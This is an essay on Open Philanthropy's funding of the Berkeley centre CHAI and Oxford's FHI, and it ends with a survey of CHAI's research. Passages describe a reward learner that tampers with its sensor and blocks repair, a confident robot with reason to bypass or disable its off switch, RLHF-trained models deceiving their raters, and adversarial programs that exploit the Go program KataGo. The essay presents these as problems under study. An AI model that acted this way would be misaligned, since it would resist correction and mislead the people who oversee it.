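# Funding university centres for AI safety: the grants to CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute

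## Why a foundation would pay for a university centre

AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, which includes making them do what people intend. From 2016 the American foundation Open Philanthropy funded groups doing this research inside universities. The main recipients were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set up CHAI in 2016, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran FHI from 2005 until Oxford closed it in 2024. Academic centres like these are research groups inside a university that have their own name, director and budget.

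Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend them, and Good Ventures pays out most of the money. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had begun working on AI safety in 2015.

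AI safety was a small and poorly regarded field, which was the first reason for a foundation to fund university centres, even though universities are slow and the money could have gone elsewhere.

### AI safety in 2015 and 2016

Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five organisations working on the subject. Three were so new that they had no budget to report. The other two, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent non-profit in California, each ran on roughly $1 million a year. The one large gift was the $10 million that Elon Musk gave in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, to distribute to researchers. About 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million, far more than was available.

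AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Technical research at universities accounted for none of this in the first two years and about $1.2 million in 2016. At the end of that year MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably came next, with the equivalent of three or four full-time people. These figures are rough, because they leave out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as software verification, for reasons other than AI safety, and because the company share relies on a guess of $300,000 per researcher. Even if all the figures were doubled, the field would still be tiny. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about $5.6 million over five years, or $1.1 million a year, which is a sixth of the field's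 estimated spending in 2016.

Many AI researchers thought AI safety was not science. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by someone who entered AI research in those years, describes colleagues dismissing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". Russell had co-written the main AI textbook, but the same colleagues dismissed him as part of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had displaced. In an interview that appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared the worry about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem for some later century.

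There is a serious objection behind the mockery. If the dangerous systems are decades away and nobody knows how engineers will build them, research done now will probably concern the wrong kind of machine. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, had given this objection a good deal of weight. In a 2016 post also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within twenty years. He defined this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings on a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Second, he had learned of technical problems that people could already work on. One concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward,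 such as the score in a video game. A more capable system, acting outside a game, might find that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it and then stop anyone from repairing the sensor. Tests on a weaker version might never reveal the flaw. Computer scientists can use existing tools to study how to design a learner without this incentive.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed eminent AI researchers in 2016 and concluded that few saw a threat. Of his 80 respondents, 67.5% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and 25% answered "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about dates. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*,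 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked a more useful question, which was whether society should give research on reducing AI's risks more or less priority. They surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 352 who responded, 48% wanted more priority and 12% wanted less. Only 21% of those invited took part, though they resembled the non-respondents in seniority, citations and country. Three of the paper's five authors had posts at FHI.

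Karnofsky and his colleagues spoke to 25 AI researchers they did not know well, deliberately looking for critics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent people whom they suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Most of the researchers had not thought much about AI risk. Karnofsky thought this was because the field gave them little incentive to do so, and because the few organisations working on the subject employed few people with a background in mainstream AI. The subject lacked academic legitimacy, meaning acceptance by other researchers as proper work for a university, which shows in posts, publications and public grants. A doctoral student who privately agreed with Russell might still see no prospect of a supervisor, a job or a conference that would take the paper.

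### How a centre works inside a university

A centre normally has no legal existence. The university signs the grant agreement, holds the money and employs the staff, and it does so through a host department, the faculty or department to which the centre belongs. The department usually has to approve each new post and each grant application before it goes out. It has a stake in these decisions because it finds the offices, runs the payroll and carries an employer's duties when a contract ends. A centre can therefore have money and still be unable to hire, as happens in a hiring freeze, when the department refuses all new staff.

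Academic research depends on the principal investigator, an established academic who applies for the grant, answers to the funder for it, and supervises the junior researchers and students it pays for. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), the public account of a grant to FHI, lists among the foundation's reservations that junior researchers there received little attention from a principal investigator.

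Universities also charge overheads, a percentage on top of the direct cost of research, to pay for buildings, libraries and administration. Private foundations commonly pay a lower rate than governments, so a department may see a centre funded by gifts as an expense, even if it looks well funded from outside.

Unrestricted funding, which a centre may spend on any of its work, matters more in a university than its size suggests. Most of a centre's researchers hold fixed-term contracts that last as long as a particular grant, which makes planning awkward. In 2017, FHI took in and spent about £1 million a year. Its income came mostly from academic grants that arrived in irregular lumps, and it held about £327,000 in unrestricted funds. Open Philanthropy added £1 million to that reserve. With more than a year's costs in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant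 application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

Spending a university grant and training researchers both take years. To allow for university paperwork, AI Impacts assumed that researchers who won the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015 spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and five or six in the United States. A student who joined a new American centre in 2016 would typically have finished in 2021 or 2022, and would not have had students of their own for some years after that.

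### What a centre adds, and what else the money could buy

The Future of Life Institute's awards were project grants, which pay named people to work on a stated question for two or three years. In early 2017, AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the current round of academic grants would end. It suggested that people trained on those projects might by then find places at the new centres.

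A centre can offer researchers posts that outlast any one project. It can take doctoral students, which requires a university that can award degrees and a professor willing to supervise. People working elsewhere can visit, and curious students can talk to researchers in the field before committing their careers to it. A centre also has the university's name, which is the hardest of these benefits to get elsewhere. Open Philanthropy hoped that CHAI would help establish safety's place within machine learning, and a Berkeley professor could plausibly do that where a newly registered charity could not.

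A funder could instead back an independent charity, which can hire whom it likes, as quickly as it likes, and deal with its donors without going through a department. Open Philanthropy knew this route from its research on the history of philanthropy. It recounts that one founder committed $25 million over five years in 2001 to start the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, while the funder of an older think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, gave $175,000 in its first year and told it to find other supporters. The idea for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities came from its funder, according to Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study*. But think tanks address legislators and journalists, whereas AI safety needed to persuade machine learning researchers, which MIRI had not done after more than a decade as an independent organisation. MIRI's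 work drew on formal logic and mathematics and had little to do with deep learning, which was then spreading quickly through the field.

Company labs had standing among AI researchers, high salaries and the most advanced systems. But their safety teams were very small, and AI Impacts noted that no company had publicly committed to enlarging them. Several key researchers had already left MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised the field's recorded spending without necessarily adding to its output. If companies were going to hire safety researchers, somebody had to train new ones, and a university was the obvious place to do it. But a foundation that paid for the training would in effect subsidise some very rich employers.

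A company also decides what its staff may publish. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their publication rules from around 2022, as they began to sell products. It also points out that less than a decade ago an academic could easily afford the handful of processors needed to train a language model. So in 2016 a funder had no strong reason to think that universities would soon be unable to study the most advanced systems.

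### The historical argument

Another reason Open Philanthropy gave for the CHAI grant was that new academic centres were "a very common part" of successful philanthropic efforts to build other fields. Field-building here means spending intended to create a lasting research community rather than one particular result. The foundation described its claim about centres as an impression from an investigation still in progress.

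Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had joined the foundation's staff, carried out the investigation and published it the year after the grant. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) covers eight fields: bioethics, geriatric medicine and environmentalism in the United States, animal advocacy, neoliberal economics, the American conservative legal movement, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. His main finding is that funders have tried most of the obvious methods of building a young field, and that these "often work". For academic fields, he lists workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres.

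Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most thorough case and the one that best supports funding centres. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and its early staff wrote two of the field's founding texts. In a 1972 survey, no American medical school that responded required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84% did. Muehlhauser puts the philanthropic cost at $10 million to $20 million. He also thinks the funders "got lucky", because American doctors had largely given up medical ethics as a subject and bioethicists faced little competition. In Europe, the medical profession kept its authority and bioethicists remained marginal. The Hastings Center was an independent institute,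 so even this case does not show that a centre has to be in a university.

Law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, depended heavily on Henry Manne, who founded the first law-school centre for the subject in Miami, then moved it to Emory and finally to George Mason University. The Olin Foundation copied the idea at elite law schools in the 1980s, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt they had to keep up. A funder of AI safety would hope for the same effect from a host university's prestige.

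The fields of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom with tiny machines) barely grew. Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. The resemblance to AI safety after *Superintelligence* is uncomfortable, and it is a fair argument for funding someone like Russell. But Muehlhauser acknowledges that both fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful.

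These cases cannot show whether a centre helps a field, because Muehlhauser's study does not count the centres that led nowhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders try to build 100 fields and found academic centres in 90 of them. Twenty fields flourish, and 18 of those had centres. Centres are then "very common" among the successes, at 90%, but they made no difference, because the success rate is 20% both with a centre (18 of 90) and without one (2 of 10). Muehlhauser drew his candidates partly from collections of philanthropy's achievements, and chose among them by how closely they resembled AI safety and how well historians had covered them. Historians seldom write about centres that closed without achieving anything. His two failures, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, do not provide the missing evidence, because he describes no well-funded university centre in either field.

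Causation may also run the other way, because universities like to open centres in subjects that are already growing. Environmentalism, one of the largest successes on the list, grew mostly from small donors and local groups. Muehlhauser calls his accounts impressions, says that those of fields other than bioethics are even more likely to be mistaken, and finds it hard to know how bioethics would have fared without its early funders. His evidence makes a centre sensible to try, but it doesn't show how likely one is to succeed, and the foundation's phrase about successful efforts makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

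The cases are more informative about how long a field takes to build. Bioethics went from its first major institute to a required course in most American medical schools in fifteen years, helped by luck and a lack of competition. Law and economics began at Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and entered the academic mainstream in the 1980s. Karnofsky thought philanthropy well suited to slow work of this kind, but he was also making AI a priority because transformative AI might be only twenty years away. To be ready by then, AI safety would have to grow faster than law and economics did, at something like the pace of bioethics.

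## The 2016 grant that founded CHAI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch CHAI. It was the foundation's largest grant on AI risk up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from that September. The foundation had discussed supporting Stuart Russell's work with him several times, and the talks turned to a new centre after the foundation made AI risk a major priority for 2016. Open Philanthropy published its reasons, Russell's budget estimates and a numerical forecast, so outsiders can compare the results with the foundation's expectations. Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication, so it is unlikely to contain frank criticism of Russell or the university.

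### The people and the research topics

Russell led the centre, with seven other professors as co-principal investigators or collaborators. Three, like Russell, were at Berkeley: the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. The other four were computer scientists, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. All eight already had university posts, so the centre could take on students without first creating professorships.

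Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the centre might study. One was value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people value, through methods such as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, whereas the inverse method infers from a person's behaviour what reward they were probably pursuing. For example, a system that watched a cook strain a sauce twice might infer, without being told, that she wants it smooth. The centre might combine evidence from sources such as text and video, which record people's choices in far more situations than a laboratory could stage.

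Another topic was how to give a machine goals that involve terms like "health" and "death", which people have only partly defined and a machine can only partly observe. A medical system can measure a pulse but not health as a whole, and people disagree about whether a patient with a heartbeat but no brain activity is alive.

The centre might also study the structure of human values, allowing for people's inconsistency and limited ability to calculate. If a man throws away his cigarettes on Monday and buys more on Tuesday, a system that takes every act as proof of what he wants will reach opposite conclusions on the two days. The system therefore needs some account of how people fall short of their own aims. The last topic was more philosophical and covered what an ideal system of values would be like, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over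 long periods.

All four topics concern what people want and how a machine could represent it. None is about looking inside a trained neural network or testing a finished system for dangerous behaviour. But these were only possible topics, so the professors could change direction as AI changed.

### The reasons for the grant

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for thinking the centre would help build the field. It expected the centre to make it much easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about the subject and discuss it, and hoped more of them would then make it their career. It thought people already working on safety might be able to spend more time on it and do better research. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI.

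The foundation also backed Russell himself because it knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI, and because it considered him a good communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

Some of these reasons do not require a centre. An ordinary research grant to Russell's laboratory would have given him and his students more time for safety work, and he would have been just as senior and persuasive. A centre matters more for attracting newcomers and giving the subject a recognised place in the university. Both benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure, and the foundation's evidence for them came from its unfinished study of other fields.

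The case for the grant also depended heavily on Russell. If no comparable academic cared as much about the subject, he would have been hard to replace. The other seven professors reduced this risk somewhat, since they could continue supervising students, but Open Philanthropy did not claim that any of them were as concerned as he was.

The argument that the money would make a difference was stronger. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide that funding soon. Without the grant, Berkeley would probably have had no centre for at least another year, only a well-known professor with a few students working on safety.

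### The budget

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Spread evenly over five years, the grant came to $1.11 million a year, which would cover 56% to 74% of the first year's budget but only 16% of the later one. If spending had risen steadily from $1.75 million in the first year to $7 million in the fifth, the total would have been about $22 million, four times the grant. This schedule is only an illustration, because Russell did not say when spending would reach $7 million. Still, the foundation was clearly paying to launch the centre rather than to run it at full size.

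Deducting 10% from the $5,555,550 grant leaves almost exactly $5 million. The foundation may have meant to give $5 million for research and added an allowance for the university's overheads, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

Russell had about $2.1 million from three other sources to support his own research and that of his students:

- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute
- about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military
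- about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research

The Leverhulme money covered ten years, so it came to only $150,000 a year. Russell had already allocated most of the $2.1 million or soon would, and it could not have filled the gap in the new centre's budget.

Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, for an "Expedition" grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. This would have added $0.7 million to $1 million a year, bringing the total from the two grants to between $1.8 million and $2.1 million a year. It would also have shown that scientists with no connection to Open Philanthropy thought the work worth funding. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the NSF's decision, because the final deadline for proposals was in January 2017, the decision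 would take at least a few months more, and competition was strong. It also thought that long-term support would help Russell recruit, which is plausible, since an American doctorate takes about as long as Open Philanthropy's grant was due to last.

The NSF bid probably failed. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, describes the centre as "supported by gifts from independent donors". He also reports that in October 2022 the NSF paid for a 51-person workshop on provably safe AI, the first CHAI workshop with government funding. Six years after its launch, CHAI as a centre had received little public money.

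### The forecast

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with recording numerical forecasts when it made grants, so that it could later check its judgement. It gave a 50% chance that, in two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

Both conditions had to hold. If they were independent and equally likely, the foundation must have thought each about 71% likely, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If it was 90% sure of the reputation, which is plausible given Russell's standing, it was only about 56% sure of the spending. Doubt about the spending would have made sense because the grant, spread evenly over its term, provided little more than half of $2 million a year. The centre would have to raise the rest or use up the grant early.

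The forecast was a reasonable test of whether CHAI would get started. A new centre that cannot hire will not spend $2 million a year, and one that hires badly may lose the respect of experts. But spending does not show that a centre has achieved anything, and CHAI could have passed that part of the test by spending the whole five-year grant in under three years, without another donor. The reputation part was also easy to pass, since it required only one favourable adviser and the foundation chose the advisers.

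The forecast did not test any of the three field-building reasons, since it did not cover how many researchers had taken up AI safety because of CHAI, whether those already in the field were doing better work, or whether other machine learning researchers had come to accept the subject. Two years was too soon to judge these with much confidence, because a student who joined at the launch would still have been midway through a doctorate. A second forecast for 2021 or 2026 could have included them.

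Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the result. According to Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, staff normally record such forecasts in an internal database and mark them true or false later, usually when they investigate a renewal. The person who made the forecast typically marks it too, which Prieto acknowledges may bias the results. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts and marked 743 true or false. They had marked another 115 "not assessed", some because the wording was too vague or subjective to settle, which could easily happen with the phrase "a reasonably good reputation".

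Even if the result were published, readers would learn little from it about the foundation's skill. Prieto measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. The foundation's average was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The CHAI forecast was 50%, so its score would be 0.25 whether the event happened, (0.5 − 1)², or not, (0.5 − 0)². It is informative only as part of a large group of 50% forecasts, about half of which should come true.

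The forecast probably came true. CHAI had an estimated budget of about $3 million for 2019, so it was probably spending $2 million a year by the forecast's date in August 2018 or soon afterwards. On reputation, Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation from an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes the centre's professors as having a very strong reputation. This support is weaker than it looks because Founders Pledge relied on current and former Open Philanthropy staff for its research. It cites the 2016 grant announcement for its praise of Russell's focus on extreme risks, and on technical research it deferred to Daniel Dewey, who handled several of Open Philanthropy's later grants for CHAI. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had also accepted three papers by CHAI researchers, which is better evidence because Open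 Philanthropy did not choose the conference's reviewers.

### Later grants, inside and outside the university

The foundation soon began funding CHAI's work through a second organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides services to academic researchers. The first of these grants, in July 2017, was for $403,890. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI had already provided CHAI with web development and help running events, and it could hire contractors, software developers or research engineers so that Berkeley didn't have to employ them.

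In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, after professors and students suggested that a shortage of engineers was holding back their research. It later gave $705,000 to pay for machine learning researchers for one more year and to support CHAI for two years.

In November 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley itself a further $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* records that the foundation also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Excluding the book promotion, these additions came to about $1.56 million, or 28% of the founding grant.

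The renewal came in January 2021, about seven months before the first five years were up. Open Philanthropy now lists it at $11,955,246 over five years, or $2.39 million a year, more than twice the rate of the founding grant. This was about a third of the $7 million a year Russell had once hoped to spend. By then CHAI had around 25 doctoral students, according to Founders Pledge. Assuming each cost $80,000 a year in stipend, fees and overheads, the students alone would have used $2 million of the $2.39 million.

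The foundation's public case for the renewal is very short, and shorter than its case for the smaller 2016 grant. It said that a longer commitment and more money would let CHAI expand its research and student training, but it gave no budget, forecast or assessment of the first five years. Doubling the rate of funding suggests that the staff were satisfied, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were pleased with the research, the students or Russell's influence on public debate.

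| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of CHAI |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Support services for CHAI and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| After January 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers and support for CHAI |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
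| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Renewal |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

The grants in the table add up to about $19.6 million, of which $17.7 million went to Berkeley and $1.9 million to BERI. The true total is higher, because Open Philanthropy mentions another grant in February 2022, before the one for interns.

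The foundation revised the amount of the renewal in April 2024, probably upwards by about $600,000. By June 2022 CHAI had received just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism. The three Berkeley grants now add up to $600,000 more than that. The entry also lists almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had provided 95% of the money from these three sources, which shows how far CHAI still depended on its founding donor, although the figures leave out government grants, individual donors and the professors' own research funds.

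### Funding since the start of 2026

The renewal's five years, counted from the award, ended around January 2026. It is not publicly clear how CHAI has been funded since then. The *Donate* page on its website lists no major supporter and gives the UC Berkeley Foundation as the payee for cheques. The latest annual report on the site covers the year to May 2023, less than halfway through the renewal. Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, may have made another grant, or CHAI may still be spending the last one, since universities often let researchers use leftover grant money after the formal term ends.

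The centre does not bear all the costs of its research, because Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan employ the professors and students can win their own funding. In 2024, for example, the doctoral student Rachel Freedman won a place on a fellowship programme that funds students of cooperative AI (CHAI, *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow*, 2024). Such funding can keep research going, but it does not pay for the centre's administrators, workshops or interns. If Leverhulme's ten-year grant began around 2016, it too has ended or will end soon.

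Philanthropists have continued to spend heavily on AI safety outside universities. FAR.AI, an independent non-profit where the CHAI graduate Adam Gleave went to work, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The donors included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The sum is more than the total of Open Philanthropy's listed grants for CHAI over the previous decade, though it comes from several donors and may cover several years. If CHAI no longer has a large grant, a general shortage of money for AI safety is unlikely to be the reason.

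## What CHAI produced in ten years

Russell founded CHAI to change how AI researchers define a machine's goal. In what he calls the "standard model", a designer writes down an objective, such as winning at chess or keeping people on a website, and the machine pursues it. This goes wrong when the objective leaves out something that matters. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) instead proposes a machine whose objective is to help people get the future they prefer. The machine starts out uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence of it.

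### The assistance game

The mathematical version of this idea is the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, defined it with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world, and at each step both receive the reward R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the human's action and b is the robot's. The parameter θ describes what the human wants, and only she knows it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Both players try to maximise the expected total reward.

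Suppose a robot is helping a woman pack for a trip. If she packs a swimsuit, the robot can infer that she is more likely to be going to the beach and fetch the sunscreen. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot would study her as if she were alone. In the cooperative game, she gains from being understood, so she might lay the swimsuit where the robot can see it, even if that slows her packing. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found this behaviour when they solved larger games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human acted partly to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

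### The off-switch example

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to protect its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

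Say U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which it is. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. In general,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to someone who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it expects the action to help. For example, if the bad outcome were −5 instead of −20, acting at once would be worth 4, and deferring would still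 be worth 6.

The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning might trip the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U by waiting.

### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the value of U. In the original example, deferring is then worth 6 − 14e. An unsure robot therefore does better to defer than to switch off even when the human's judgement is quite poor, as long as she errs less than 43% of the time.

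A robot that is confident its action is good has little reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. Suppose it thinks an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 9.7, and deferring to a human who errs with probability e has an expected value of 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and has a reason to bypass one who ever errs. This is a serious weakness, because a machine that keeps learning about people will usually become more certain, and may be certain of something false.

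Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors accept the point and argue that a robot's deference should depend on who can switch it off. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In other cases they want designers to give the robot an accurate measure of its own uncertainty, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend on the designer's model of people being right, which is close to the problem the off switch was supposed to solve. They also acknowledge that if the robot can learn about U in other ways, it might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

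Later work has tested the assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. Her decision can then reflect only what she has seen, and the simple inequality is no longer enough to determine whether the machine should defer to her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports half of the original claim. It argues that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want, though that uncertainty isn't enough by itself.

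*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper criticism that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether she has one. A woman torn between her career and caring for her father may have no underlying trade-off between the two for a machine to discover. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies to a related worry about conflicting values that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, and that human survival is not a dilemma. His reply works well for extinction, which almost everyone ranks as the worst outcome, but it is less help to someone designing an assistant for the woman and her father.

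### Whether the theory fits language models

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In the early method, the number of options the robot had to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. Malik and his co-authors removed that exponential factor and allowed for a human who is not fully rational, but the games stayed small. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies with around ten possible goals or fewer, set in small grids where the player might collect lemons or gemstones.

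Meanwhile, the AI industry took a different approach. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model trained this way has no explicit list of what its user might want, with a probability for each item, and it isn't trained to plan using one. One can fairly object that CHAI spent its early years on theory for a kind of machine that nobody was building.

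CHAI answers that RLHF has the faults the theory was meant to prevent. Laidlaw and his co-authors, all at Berkeley, point out that the training can reward a model for fooling its raters. Rating one answer at a time also discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user actually wants, so asking a good question helps the model earn it. CHAI researchers also studied RLHF directly in 2024, including cases where a system deceives evaluators who can see only part of what it did.

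The Berkeley group built an assistant for Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, to show that the approach could work at a larger scale. The assistant helps a human build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses she wants. Each correct block placed or removed earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do very little because most of its guesses early in training were wrong, and even the improved versions built only about 7% of the house. The group's method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the human's next actions and the likely rewards, and a separate search procedure to plan from these predictions. It built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from about 200 to 158.

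Real players also needed fewer actions with its help, and they rated it almost as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it took down the rest of the extra row.

This is a good result, but Minecraft is a favourable setting because every block is either right or wrong, and much of what people ask of a language model can't be scored that way. Laidlaw and his co-authors propose a way to train language models with assistance games, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question. The paper describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language, though its experiments use another language model in place of a real user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences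 to change from one round to the next. Researchers are still developing the theory and have begun to apply it to the systems people use. So far there is better evidence for CHAI's criticisms of RLHF than for assistance games as a solution.

### The attack on Go programs

In CHAI's most striking experiment, Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The experiment had little to do with assistance games, and nothing in the centre's 2016 list of topics suggested it.

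The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to exploit KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not look at its internal weights. As the adversary improved, they gave it stronger versions of KataGo to play.

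The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps a move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million steps, which can take more than an hour a move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

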